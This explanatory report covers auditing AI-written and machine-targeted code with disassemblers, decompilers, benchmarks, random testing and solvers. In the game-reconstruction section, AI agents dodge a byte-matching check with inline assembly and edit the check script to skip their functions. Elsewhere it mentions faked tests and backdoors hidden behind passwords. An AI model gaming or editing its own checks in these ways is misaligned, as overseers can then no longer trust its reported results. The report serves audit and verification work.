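# Reverse engineering and decompilation for auditing AI-made code and protocols that were not written for people

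## What machine-targeted artifacts are and what an audit must establish

Reverse engineering means finding out what a program does by examining the program itself, without the plans its makers worked from. Security researchers do it to viruses, and companies do it to old systems whose authors have left. AI-made machine-targeted artifacts are a new use for it. A machine-targeted artifact is code, a data format or a message scheme made for machines to use, with no requirement that a person can read it. Language models write most of the new code at the leading AI companies, and part of what they write, or may soon write, is of this kind. An auditor is anyone who has to vouch for such an artifact, whether a security team, a regulator or a customer about to install it.

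### From source code to binary

A processor, the chip that runs programs, carries out small instructions, such as adding two numbers, copying a number into memory, or jumping elsewhere in the program if the last result was zero. The instructions are numbers, and hardly anyone writes them by hand. Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C or Python, and a program called a compiler translates it into those numbers. The essay *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, by engrlog, traces this practice to Grace Hopper's work of 1952, which cut a month of hand coding to five minutes.

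Here is a small piece of C that works out a bill:

```c
/* amount due, sales tax included */
double total(double price, double quantity, double rate) {
    double net = price * quantity;
    return net + net * rate;
}
```

The first line is a comment, a note to human readers that the compiler skips. The type "double" marks each value as a number that can have a fractional part. The rest multiplies the price by the quantity, names the result "net", and returns it with the tax added.

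Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) likens a compiler to a conveyor belt. The compiler splits the text into words and symbols, builds a tree of how they fit together, and keeps a table of the names. It then rewrites the tree in an intermediate form on which well-known procedures can simplify the calculation, maps the result to instructions and writes them to a file. For AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design inside most phones, the function above can come out as twelve bytes. In hexadecimal notation, two characters to a byte, they are:

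```
00 08 61 1e  00 00 42 1f  c0 03 5f d6
```

Those bytes hold three instructions: multiply, multiply-and-add, return. A program in this form is a binary. The comment and the names are gone. Price, quantity and rate are now in registers, which are numbered slots inside the processor, and nothing records that they concern money. Only the compiler's choice of instruction still indicates their type. The order of work has also changed slightly, since one instruction now does both the second multiplication and the addition. In a longer program, loops and conditions turn into jumps, and the compiler may merge one function into another. Many binaries still include a table of function names for debugging. A publisher can delete that table without changing how the program runs, which leaves a stripped binary.

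Very little in the bytes is redundant. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) explains that each AArch64 instruction is a 32-bit word with separate fields for the operation, the registers and any constant. A single bit can determine whether a comparison allows for negative numbers. Tools recover part of what the compiler discarded. A disassembler turns the bytes back into named instructions, and a decompiler goes further and produces approximate source code, usually C-like.

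People routinely run machine code that nobody has read. As the blogger es617 points out, nobody goes through the output of GCC, the standard free C compiler, function by function. This works because a compiler follows a specification and gives the same output for the same input, so reading the source is close to reading the program itself. A language model, by contrast, can give different output each time it receives the same prompt.

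### Four kinds of artifact, some of them forecasts

The most common kind of machine-targeted artifact is ordinary-looking source code, in a language such as Python or Rust, that a model wrote and no person has read. It is a borderline case because people could read it, but there is a great deal of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, wrote that people were still reading the code a model generation or so earlier, but that staff now have to ask one copy of the model to read what another has produced.

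A C compiler written in early 2026 by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools and some independence) illustrates what such code can contain. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude spent two weeks and about $20,000 producing 100,000 lines of Rust with minimal supervision. In *An LLM generated C compiler*, Jones (2026) tested the compiler's behavior and found that it handled correct C programs well. But at least one of its optimizations did nothing, even though the source contains code that ostensibly performs it. Someone who read only the source would probably have concluded that the optimization worked.

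Languages designed for models are a smaller category, and some are much harder for people to read than others. Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released NanoLang in January 2026. Its intended users are language models, but Hubbard describes its syntax as "optimized for both human readability and AI code generation". When Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, asked Claude for a program in NanoLang, the first attempt did not compile. A coding agent with access to the project's examples then got it working, which suggests that a model can pick up a language it has hardly seen in training. *A Language for Agents* also suggests that new languages can succeed with agents, possibly by keeping syntax the models already know.

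Other designs drop the human reader. ilo (2026) is, by its own description, a language that "AI agents write, not humans", and its documentation happens to show the same bill calculation as above. After a short header that names the function and its three inputs, p, q and r, the whole of the work is:

```
s=*p q;t=*s r;+s t
```

A patient reader can work out what the function does. Its inputs are price, quantity and rate; "s" is price times quantity, "t" is "s" times rate, and the result is "s" plus "t". The code is compressed to save tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write and providers charge for. The project reports 10 tokens for the function, including the header, and 30 for a Python version. It also reports 20 characters, but there are 36. *ALM*, by yonifra, is meant to go further. It replaces keywords with 24 single-character symbols and leaves people only a configuration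 file to edit. *Token Sugar* (2025) is less drastic and lets a model write Python in shorthand that software can expand back into ordinary Python. Its 799 abbreviations saved up to 15.1% of tokens.

People can install several of these languages today, but few do. Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* reports that, as of March 2026, Andrea Griffiths of the code-hosting company GitHub had seen attempts at AI-first languages but none with meaningful adoption. The makers of ilo warn users to expect breaking changes.

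Machine code that AI writes directly, without source code, is still mostly a forecast. Elon Musk made the best-known version of that forecast on 11 February 2026, at a staff meeting of his AI company xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that he made the meeting public on X. He said that perhaps by the end of the year "you don't even bother doing coding", because the AI would create the binary directly. NDTV also quotes his claim that the result would be "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler". A few minutes earlier, according to the meeting transcript, *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), an xAI engineer said that the models' code still needs review.

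The programmer who blogs as ploeh doubts the forecast that models will write machine code directly, because a binary for one family of processors does not run on another. Stephen Cass of *IEEE Spectrum*, whose remarks Slashdot also reports, proposes that models instead write intermediate code, one level higher, which an ordinary compiler can translate for each kind of chip. He concedes that programs would still become "inscrutable black boxes".

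es617 agreed with the engineers who called Musk's idea crazy, at least for the present, but there is now more evidence that a model could do it. In November 2026 Chacón Sartori gave six models a small working program as ones and zeros and asked, in a sentence or two, for a change in its behaviour. The models had no tools and one attempt each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 491 of 500 runs, including 94 of the 100 in which the prompt held no information about the source. In ten of its eleven failures across the whole study, the edited code was one bit away from what a compiler would have produced. Four of the other models solved between 5 and 18 percent. The programs were only about 1.5 kilobytes, and the models altered existing programs rather than writing new ones, so Musk's forecast is still some way off. But some of the edits already create a problem for auditors. On tasks that called for changed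 instructions, about half of Opus 5.5's successful edits changed fewer bytes than recompiling would have, so the finished file no longer matches what the compiler produces from the corresponding source.

Messages are the remaining kind of artifact. Agents send each other requests and results, in a format that can be as terse as the machines at both ends can process. Some agents agree on a format between themselves, or exchange lists of numbers instead of text. *LLMON* (2026) proposes a markup language for a related case, the interface between software and a language model. A message's effect depends on its receiver, so an auditor who has captured the traffic still needs to know how the receiver will act on it.

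### Opaque by neglect and opaque by intent

es617 thinks that binaries without source would leave "nothing to audit". That goes too far. Analysts of malicious software work on binaries whose authors have every reason to withhold the source. What changes is how hard the work is, and much of that depends on why the artifact is hard to read.

Most of the artifacts above are opaque through neglect. A compiler drops variable names because a processor doesn't need them, and ilo was designed to save tokens. These tools leave regular patterns in their output, which a patient person or a program can learn. Other artifacts are opaque by intent, because someone has hidden a function or applied obfuscation, which means changing a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents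 could detect backdoors, which are hidden functions that give someone access or control the user did not agree to. Michał Kowalczyk, who collaborated on the work, is known for finding malicious code in Polish trains, so the problem is older than AI-written software.

An auditor cannot sort artifacts into these two classes by looking at them. A harmless stripped binary normally lacks names and comments, but their absence can also hide a backdoor. Some cases fall between the two classes. Bodkin and colleagues list misbehaviour that researchers have documented in AI systems, including incomplete implementations and faked tests. A faked test misleads the reader even though the source is legible and nothing in it is obfuscated.

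### Four questions for an audit

An auditor can find out what an artifact does in two ways. Static analysis examines a program without running it, for instance by reading a disassembler's listing, and can reach code that seldom runs. Dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does, which gives direct evidence, but only about the inputs tried. Chacón Sartori scored the edited files dynamically, by running them in a sealed environment with no network and using a script to compare their output with the expected output.

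An audit must also establish whether the program does anything else. This is harder, because a program can do everything its user asked for and something more. Each task in that study came with tests of behaviour that was supposed to stay the same, and more than half of the edits that failed testing had broken some of it. Each edit that passed was checked with only five to eight tests, and one containing a backdoor that opens only for a secret password would pass too. A programming language can reduce what an auditor has to check. In Zero, a language for agents from the web-hosting company Vercel, any function that interacts with the outside world must declare it, and the compiler enforces this. An auditor can therefore tell from a function's first line whether it can reach the network (InfoQ, 2026).

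An audit must establish whether the version the auditor reads is faithful, meaning that it behaves as the artifact it describes. In version 0.2.0 of Zero, the readable text files were the program. From version 0.3.0, InfoQ reports, the compiler no longer accepts the text files and instead reads a binary file that stores the program as a graph. Software now generates the text from that graph, so someone who audits the text is trusting the generator. Carelessness can also make a readable version unfaithful, as when the source on file is older than the program in use.

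In one of Chacón Sartori's tasks, three instructions in a 1,544-byte file decided the outcome. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found and fixed them from the raw bits with 49,516 output tokens, but needed only 3,730 when the prompt included a disassembler's listing. Over the whole study, a solved run with that model cost $0.11 without the listing and about $0.01 with it. Human attention is scarcer than computation. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the volume of code had risen while human review comments per line had fallen, and that code submitted from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line still.

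## How disassemblers and decompilers recover readable code

A decompiler works backwards through the stages of a compiler. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Maurice Halstead's D-Neliac showed that software could turn machine code back into something like source. Most current tools follow a design from the 1990s by Cifuentes, who divided the work into a front end, a middle and a back end, as compiler writers do. Two of the most widely used are Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency released for free in 2019, and IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler from Hex-Rays, whose decompiler is also called Hex-Rays. University researchers often use the open-source tool angr. All of them go through roughly the same steps, and since each step works on the output of earlier ones, an early mistake can cause errors in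 many later steps.

### Finding the instructions

The tool starts with a file. A loader reads the file's header, which lists the regions that hold code and data and gives the address where the program starts. The disassembler then has to turn the bytes in the code regions into instructions. On a 64-bit Arm chip every instruction takes four bytes, which helps. On x86 processors, the family in most PCs and servers, an instruction can take anything from one byte to fifteen, and nothing marks where one ends and the next begins. These six bytes are a complete x86 function:

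```
8d 04 bf 01 c0 c3
```

A disassembler that starts at the first byte prints:

```
lea eax,[rdi+rdi*4]
add eax,eax
ret
```

If the disassembler starts one byte later, it prints "add al,0xbf", then "add eax,eax" and "ret". This code is also valid and looks normal, but it computes something else.

Disassemblers have two basic ways to choose which bytes to decode. Linear sweep begins at the first byte of a code region and decodes one instruction after another to the end. It also decodes any tables or constants that the compiler has put among the instructions, and an instruction wrongly decoded from this data may include the first bytes of the real instruction that follows. Recursive traversal begins at the program's entry point and follows the jumps and calls, so it decodes only what the program can apparently reach. It has trouble with indirect jumps such as "jmp rax", which jumps to whatever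 address the register rax holds. Unless the disassembler can work out the possible addresses, it misses the code behind the jump. *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023) points out that C compilers use indirect jumps widely. Practical tools therefore follow the jumps first and then search the gaps for bytes that look like the start of a function. Any remaining gaps may contain data or unexamined functions.

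### Functions and the paths through them

Next the tool groups the instructions into functions. The target of a call instruction is probably the start of a function, and so is any place where the code saves registers in the way compilers usually do on entry. The tool can still get the boundaries wrong. Some compilers end one function by jumping into another instead of calling it, and the decompiler may then join the two. If the compiler has copied a short function into every place that used it, there is no separate function to find. IDA also compares functions with signatures for standard libraries, so analysts don't have to work out what the matching functions do.

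Within each function, the tool builds a control-flow graph. Its nodes are basic blocks, stretches of instructions that the processor runs straight through, and its edges are the possible jumps between them. A conditional jump gives two edges. A "switch" statement, which picks one of many cases, often compiles to an indirect jump through a table of addresses, and the tool has to find the table and its length to draw the edges. In an example from *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (2023), IDA 7.6 did not recognise a newer compiler's switch code and output a bare "jmp rax" in place of the cases. Fixing this took a newer version of IDA and some manual work. Dynamic analysis can also fill in missing edges, because running the program shows where its indirect jumps go for the inputs tried.

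### Lifting, data flow and a multiplication by ten

x86 has a very large set of instructions, and many do more than their names suggest. An addition, for instance, also records whether the result was zero. Lifting rewrites each instruction as a few simple operations in an intermediate representation that spells out every effect. Ghidra's representation is P-code and Hex-Rays's is microcode. Lifting can translate each instruction correctly and still miss what two of them do together. On 64-bit Arm, programs often build the address of a variable with a pair of instructions, ADRP and ADD. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH*, found that decompilers often left such pairs as plain arithmetic on numbers. When the researchers tried to rebuild working programs from the output, about 30% of the attempts for 64-bit Arm failed because the pieces no longer linked together, against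 4 to 8% for the other processors.

Data-flow analysis then follows each value from the place that computes it to the places that use it, and substitutes one expression into another. On Linux, the caller of the six-byte function puts its argument, x, in the register edi, which is the lower half of rdi, and expects the answer in eax. The first instruction adds x to four times x and leaves 5x in eax. The second adds eax to itself, which makes 10x, and the third returns. Nothing later uses the side effects of the addition, so the decompiler drops them and prints:

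```c
return x * 10;
```

This is correct for any x, but it does not show why anyone wanted ten times x. The function might convert centimetres to millimetres, or it might make room for the next digit while a program reads a number from the keyboard. The source may not have contained a ten, because a compiler can turn "x * 5 * 2" into the same six bytes. *CoDe-R* (2026) notes that compilers often map different sources to identical machine code, so the original source cannot be identified from the machine code. A decompiler can at best produce one of the programs that would have compiled to this binary.

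Data-flow analysis is less reliable when values pass through memory, because the tool may not detect that two pointers refer to the same place. It also relies on the convention for which registers hold arguments. If a function takes its argument in a different register, the decompiled version can have a missing parameter or a variable with no apparent source. *SoK* (2026) lists non-standard calling conventions and heavy optimisation among the things that break traditional decompilers.

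### Types, structure and names

The bytes don't record types, so the decompiler infers them from how the program uses each value. It treats a value used as an address as a pointer, and it treats values as signed if the conditional jump that compares them allows for negative numbers. A wrong inference can be hard to notice because the resulting code may still be easy to read. One DEBENCH test function checks five signed integers in order and returns the position of the first that is not greater than zero. angr's version is a neat chain of conditions, but it makes all five integers unsigned. An unsigned integer cannot be negative, so an input of −1 becomes 4,294,967,295 and passes the check. Ghidra's version is harder to read, with an assignment inside a condition and a branch that returns "(0 < e) + 4", but it gives the right answer for every input the researchers tried.

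The next step, structuring, turns the control-flow graph into loops and conditionals. Where neither fits, the decompiler uses "goto", a jump to another line, and a function with dozens of gotos is very hard to read. Abusabha and Hwang describe several ways to remove them. One system, DREAM, rearranges conditions until the jumps disappear, but removing gotos aggressively can produce deep nesting and duplicated code. A later system, SAILR, detects traces of particular compiler optimisations and undoes only those, because some gotos were in the programmer's own source.

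The decompiler names variables last, and for a stripped binary it uses placeholders such as "uVar1". Some tools replace these with better names using rules. For example, the first argument of the standard function strcpy is the place a text is copied to, so "destination" is a safe name for it. Other tools use a trained model. VarBERT was trained on programs compiled twice, once with the names and once without. Learned names are guesses, so an auditor cannot tell from the name "packet_size" alone whether the value is the size of a packet.

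### A division by three and the habits of compilers

The decompiler could recover the multiplication by ten with ordinary algebra. For division it needs to know something about compilers. Processors divide much more slowly than they multiply, so when a program divides an unsigned 32-bit number x by 3, a compiler typically produces a multiplication and a shift:

```
mov  eax,edi
mov  edx,0xAAAAAAAB
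imul rax,rdx
shr  rax,33
ret
```

In decimal the constant is 2,863,311,531. A right shift of 33 bits divides by 2³³, which is 8,589,934,592, and throws away the remainder. If x is 10, the product is 28,633,115,310, or about 3.33 times 2³³, and the function correctly returns 3.

The constant works because it is (2³³ + 1)/3. Multiplying x by it and dividing by 2³³ gives x/3 plus a small excess, x/(3 × 2³³), which is below 1/6 for every 32-bit x. The fractional part of x/3 is at most 2/3, so the result never reaches the next whole number.

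A compiler may turn "x / 3" into "(x * 0xAAAAAAAB) >> 33". A decompiler that applies only algebraic rules prints the second expression, which is accurate, but few readers would recognize it as division. To print "x / 3", the decompiler needs a rule for this particular idiom. *Beyond the C* (2022) notes that such transformations can be very hard to reverse without hand-made patterns for each compiler. Experts wrote the early collections of patterns by hand. According to Abusabha and Hwang, a newer system, PIdARCI, finds patterns by compiling program templates with many constants, compiler versions and settings, then grouping the instruction sequences that recur. Someone still has to work out by hand how to recover the original constant.

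When a tool doesn't recognize an idiom, the listing can be correct but harder to read, as with the division, or it can be missing code, as with the switch statement, where IDA 7.6 lost the code for every case.

### Machine code that no compiler wrote

Decompilers might do worse on machine code that an AI model writes or optimises directly, because the model need not follow any compiler's habits. The early steps should mostly still work, since the processor's manual defines what each instruction does, whoever wrote the code. Problems would arise where the tools rely on convention to find where functions start, tell which registers hold the arguments, work out how a switch finds its cases and recognise a division.

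A model could also use shortcuts that a compiler would avoid. If x will always stay below 2³¹, for example, the model's code can divide it by 3 by multiplying by 0x55555556 and keeping the upper 32 bits of the product, which saves the shift. The result is correct for every x below 2³¹, but at 2³¹ it is 715,827,883 instead of 715,827,882. A decompiler with a loose rule for divisions would print "x / 3" and hide the difference from the auditor.

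Nobody seems to have published a test of decompilers on machine code that an AI wrote from scratch, so the evidence is indirect. The switch that IDA 7.6 failed on came from an ordinary compiler that was newer than the tool. DEBENCH rebuilt programs from decompiled code and found that 26.5% of those originally compiled with Clang behaved at least partly like the original, against 10.2% for GCC, although the source was the same. The study didn't isolate the cause of this difference, so it is weak evidence about idioms in particular.

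Models learn machine code largely from compiler output. Claude Opus 5.5's one-bit misses in Chacón Sartori's experiment suggest that the model was imitating a compiler. But it was editing compiled programs, and many of its successful edits still differed from the compiler's version. The C compiler that Claude agents wrote in early 2026 is another intermediate case. Its output presumably has its own patterns, regular enough for a decompiler to recognize, but developers have had little reason to build decompilers that recognize them.

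The inference is plausible but so far untested. It would matter less if models wrote intermediate code for an ordinary compiler to translate, as Stephen Cass proposed, because the last stages of compilation would still leave their usual patterns.

### Decompilers built on language models

Since 2018 researchers have also treated decompilation as translation. They compile large amounts of source code, keep both versions, and train a model to produce the source from the machine code. If the model has seen enough examples, it needs no hand-written rule for division by 3. It learns which source usually goes with such instructions, but the method doesn't guarantee that the source it produces computes the same thing as the machine code.

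*ASAP* (Zhuang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes two approaches. End-to-end systems translate assembly, the disassembler's output, directly into C. They cannot inherit a decompiler's mistakes, but assembly is long and unlike most of a language model's training data. Refinement systems start from the output of a decompiler such as Ghidra or IDA and rewrite it as cleaner code. This is easier for the model and usually works better, but if the decompiler has mistaken signed numbers for unsigned ones, the model tends to keep that mistake in the cleaner code.

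ASAP gives its model both the assembly, which a separate network compresses into 32 vectors, and Ghidra's output. During training, the researchers hid parts of Ghidra's output so that the model could not simply copy it. When they replaced the vectors with those of another, randomly chosen function, the share of functions that passed their tests fell from 71.9% to 60.7%, which shows that the model used the assembly.

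Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDecompiler*, instead trained a model to revise its work. The model writes a version of the code, and software compiles it and runs it on test inputs. If the version fails, the model receives the compiler errors or wrong outputs and can try again, for up to three attempts. In one example, the first version returned 3, 7, 9 where the original returned 3, 5, 7, and the second version was correct. The tests in this study came with the benchmarks. An auditor who has only a binary would have to create tests by running the binary.

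The two kinds of decompiler also fail differently. When Ghidra cannot determine what something is, it prints a placeholder such as "undefined4", which means four bytes of unknown type. The placeholder at least reminds an auditor to check. A language model usually replaces it with a definite type or a named field, and sometimes guesses right. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, looked at functions from GitHub that had compiled after decompilation. Of the functions where a system had introduced a field, type or function call found in neither its input nor the original source, 53% behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of the others. Function length doesn't explain the gap, but difficulty might, since harder functions could lead to both more invention and more errors.

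### What the benchmarks found

*DecompileBench* (Gao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested decompilers on 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs. It compiled and decompiled each function, then recompiled the result and put it back into its program in place of the original. A function counted as correct only if the whole program then took the same branches the same number of times as before on a set of stored inputs. Hex-Rays did best of the older tools, with 58.3% of functions recompiling and 41.8% correct, compared with 41.3% and 27.8% for Ghidra. Heavier optimisation made the task harder. Hex-Rays got 52.3% of functions right at O0, where the compiler hardly optimises, and 36.1% at O3, where it optimises aggressively.

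The same study asked several general language models to refine Hex-Rays's output, and all of them made it less correct. GPT-4o did best, with 34.6% of its functions correct. The order was reversed for readability. A judge model compared pairs of outputs while referring to the source code, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. MLM, a model specialised in decompilation, scored 1581 and Hex-Rays 1162, which corresponds to MLM winning about nine comparisons in ten. Yet only 20.0% of MLM's functions were correct. The judge agreed well with two human experts, but the researchers checked this on only 30 samples.

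Those models are old by now, but the pattern has persisted in newer tests. Liu, Raff and Micinski generated thousands of inputs for real functions and compared the decompiled version with the original on each. These are their results for 291 functions from GitHub:

| System | What it reads | Compiled | Same behaviour on every input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghidra | binary | 75% | 74% |
| Hex-Rays | binary | 81% | 78% |
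| LLM4Decompile | Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% |
| DeGPT with a Qwen model | Ghidra's output | 74% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | Hex-Rays's output | 80% | 71% |
| SK2Decompile | Hex-Rays's output | 41% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | assembly | 41% | 28% |

Almost all of the Ghidra output that compiled also behaved correctly. More functions compiled with LLM4Decompile than with Ghidra, but fewer behaved correctly. DeGPT, which makes small edits and leaves most placeholders unchanged, had results close to Ghidra's.

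The errors can be subtle. One test function converts a position into coordinates on a grid whose last column is narrower than the rest. SK2Decompile merged the two column widths into one variable. The decompiled version passed all ten of the function's tests because none of them used a position in the last column. When given one that was, the decompiled version returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6).

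A second set of 287 functions had known security flaws that made them crash on certain inputs. In 25 cases, LLM4Decompile's version compiled and no longer crashed, so an auditor testing it would have missed a flaw in the real program. Ghidra produced no such cases, though fewer than half as many of its versions compiled.

DEBENCH is a harsher test because it uses whole programs. Liu, Huang and colleagues wrote 240 small functions that each exercise one feature of C or C++, grouped them into eight files and compiled each file in 80 configurations, producing 640 binaries. Three language models scored the readability of the output from five traditional decompilers. IDA had the highest average, 5.7 out of 10. Every decompiler scored lowest on conveying what the code was for, between 2.5 and 4.0.

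The same models then had up to 50 rounds to repair each output until it compiled. With GLM-4.7 making the repairs, 445 of IDA's 640 outputs became working programs. Of those, 15 printed exactly what the original printed and another 117 got part of it right. An exact match is a strict test, because each program contains between 12 and 48 test functions and one wrong value is enough to fail it. The repair model may also have introduced some of the errors. All the C++ programs that use classes and objects failed.

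One DEBENCH result contradicts DecompileBench's finding that optimisation makes decompilation worse. Programs compiled at O3 were the hardest to read, but a larger share of them worked after rebuilding than at O0. The paper gives both 16.0% and 24.8% for O3, against 8.6% for O0. Perhaps an optimising compiler computes much of a tiny test function at compile time, which leaves less for the decompiler to get wrong. DecompileBench is probably the better guide for an auditor because its functions come from real software.

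The highest scores come from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises translated into C. In tests by Zhuang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refined Ghidra's output so that 85.7% of the HumanEval functions and 73.2% of the MBPP functions passed their tests. GPT-5.5 reached 76.4% and 67.8%, about the same as the specialised ASAP. AutoDecompiler reports that its 6.7-billion-parameter model averages 72.9% when it reads assembly, against 57.9% for GPT-5.6, and that its own model's average rises to 79.5% when it starts from IDA's output. None of these tests includes Claude Opus 5.5, so they probably understate what the best models can do today. But both collections are public, and the models may have seen the answers in training.

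These tests also make the traditional tools look worse than they are. Ghidra scored 24.9% in the ASAP study, mainly because only 29.3% of its output compiled. About 85% of the functions that did compile passed, compared with 74% of ASAP's. This doesn't prove that Ghidra is more accurate, because the functions that compile are probably the easier ones. But its low score mostly reflects compilation failures, which don't matter to an auditor who only wants to read the code. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Liu, Raff and Micinski also ran AutoDecompiler from assembly, and it passed 1% of HumanEval and matched 2% of the GitHub functions. A difference that large on the same exercises must come partly from how the two teams ran the model.

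Nearly all of this evidence concerns C. *LLMs as Idiomatic Decompilers* (2026) notes that the C studies rely mainly on simple algorithmic functions, and it describes models trained to recover Dart and Swift instead. Ghidra and IDA produce C-like code regardless of the source language, so an auditor who decompiles an AI-written Rust program gets a C-like approximation of it.

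## Checking that the readable version matches what runs

Decompiled code can be easy to read and still be wrong, and someone who has only the code may have no way to notice. Heumann (2026) describes an extreme case in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*. Over three months, AI agents turned the binary of a first-person shooter back into C++. Heumann does not name the game, but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies it as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

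In the first month, three agents decompiled functions using IDA, and a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of the game. The code they produced was very readable but did something different from the original. Heumann and his collaborators had assumed that the decompilation was good because the game started, showed its main menu and loaded maps. The agents had given functions the wrong types and data structures the wrong layout. They had also invented some logic and removed other logic as unnecessary. Where the original game read a setting straight from memory, their version looked it up in a table, which took orders of magnitude longer.

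The reviewing agent let much of this through. It had the original game for comparison, but nobody had defined what counted as correct. The team also wanted a more modern and portable game, so some deviations were deliberate. When a worker explained a deviation in a comment, the reviewer accepted the explanation without checking it against the original. Heumann compares this to prompt injection, in which text a model reads acts on it like an instruction. The workers weren't trying to deceive anyone, but someone hiding a backdoor could write such comments on purpose.

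### The matching check

The team then added an automatic check that passed or failed each function. According to CodeReport Global's *AI Agent Code Verification* (2026), software compiled the agents' C++ with the game's original compiler and compared the resulting bytes with the game's own. When a compiler translates a function, the memory addresses of other functions and variables are not yet set, so it leaves gaps for a later tool, the linker, to fill. The check therefore compared which function or variable each gap referred to and ignored the address in it.

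Some agents tried to get around the check by putting processor instructions directly into the C++ as inline assembly, which a compiler passes through almost unchanged. This can produce the right bytes, but the reader learns no more than from a disassembler's listing. Agents also edited the checking script to skip their functions. The team moved the check to the project's automatic build system and used a cryptographic fingerprint to detect changes to the script.

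Tom's Hardware reports that by October the agents had reconstructed 99% of the game's functions, and that 83% of all its functions matched the original byte for byte. Heumann said the game was fully playable. He estimates that the work took 600 to 700 billion tokens, at a cost of about €1,200 through subscriptions or more than $200,000 otherwise.

That leaves about 16% of the functions reconstructed but unmatched. Some may do the same thing as the original and differ only in which register holds a value. Others may have the same kinds of errors as the code from the first month. That is good enough for people who want to play the game, but not for an audit, because a single function is enough for a backdoor.

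### Compiling, testing and random inputs

An auditor can't always demand identical bytes, and weaker checks take less work. The weakest check is whether the reconstruction compiles. Compiling it shows that the source code follows the rules of the language, but doesn't compare it with the original binary. CodeReport Global cites a preprint from April 2026 in which methods that aimed only at compilation produced code that compiled 99 to 100% of the time but ran correctly 32 to 42% of the time. When the methods also received feedback from running the code, it ran correctly 43 to 50% of the time.

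Tests are better evidence, but it depends on which inputs someone thought to try. Suppose a program contains a function that halves a number, and the decompiler has mistaken the number's type:

```c
unsigned halve(unsigned x) { return x / 2; }  /* original */
int      halve(int x)      { return x / 2; }  /* reconstruction */
```

Both versions take 32 bits, but the original treats every bit pattern as zero or positive, while the reconstruction treats any pattern whose top bit is 1 as negative.

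| Input bits | Original returns | Reconstruction returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0x00000007 | 3 | 3 |
| 0x7FFFFFFF | 1,073,741,823 | 1,073,741,823 |
| 0x80000000 | 1,073,741,824 | −1,073,741,824 |
| 0xFFFFFFFF | 2,147,483,647 | 0 |

The last input is 4,294,967,295 in the original and −1 in the reconstruction, where C rounds minus one half to zero. Tests with 0, 1, 7 and 100 would all pass, and so would tests with a million different inputs if all of them were below about 2.1 billion.

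Comparing the text of the two versions would not help either, because they differ only in a type. Some benchmarks still score decompilers by how many edits separate their output from the original source. AIMS's *Decompile-Bench* warns that this metric measures similarity of text, not whether the code runs correctly.

Random inputs catch this error almost at once. The two versions disagree on every input whose top bit is 1, which is half of them, so ten inputs drawn uniformly from the whole range have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all missing the error. The auditor doesn't need to know the right answers in advance, because software can run both versions on the same input and check the results against the original binary's.

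Random testing works much less well for rare conditions. If a function misbehaves on a single 32-bit value, a million random inputs have about a 0.02% chance of including it. For a function with one 32-bit input, the auditor could try all 4.3 billion values. With two such inputs there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take about 585 years at a billion a second. Someone who hides a backdoor behind a secret password can easily make the password longer than 64 bits. Software can also record which branches the inputs have reached, and an unreached branch is a good place to look. But tests that reach every branch can still miss an error. The halving function has no branches, so one test runs all of its code and can still miss the error in it.

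The comparison also has to include everything the function does besides returning a value. CodeReport Global recommends starting both versions from identical copies of the program's state, then comparing the final state, any errors, and any files written or network requests sent. Both versions also need the same clock and source of random numbers, if they use them. The article also mentions a programmer who runs the original and reconstructed functions in a simulator and compares every access to memory. This is stricter than comparing results, and it can expose a function that returns the right answer but also copies a password somewhere. It can also reject a harmless reconstruction that reads the same values in a different order.

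### Proving equivalence with a solver

A solver can deal with all the inputs together. Software first translates both versions into formulas about bits. The solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, then looks for an input on which the two results differ. The formulas for the halving functions are short:

```
original(x)       = shr(x, 1)
reconstruction(x) = sar(x + shr(x, 31), 1)
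```

Here "shr" shifts the bits right and fills the empty places with zeros. "sar" also shifts right but fills them with copies of the top bit, so a negative number stays negative. The term shr(x, 31) is the top bit of x. Adding it makes negative numbers round towards zero, as C requires.

If the input's top bit is 0, the added term is 0 and the two shifts do the same thing, so the results agree. If the input's top bit is 1, the original always returns a number whose top bit is 0. The reconstruction returns a number whose top bit is 1, except for the input 0xFFFFFFFF, where the addition wraps round to 0 and the result is 0. The results therefore differ for every input whose top bit is 1, and a solver would return one of those inputs as a counterexample.

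The auditor can also add the condition that x is below 2³¹. The solver will then find no counterexample, which proves that the two versions are equivalent for those inputs. That might be enough if the rest of the program never passes a larger number, but that would need its own proof.

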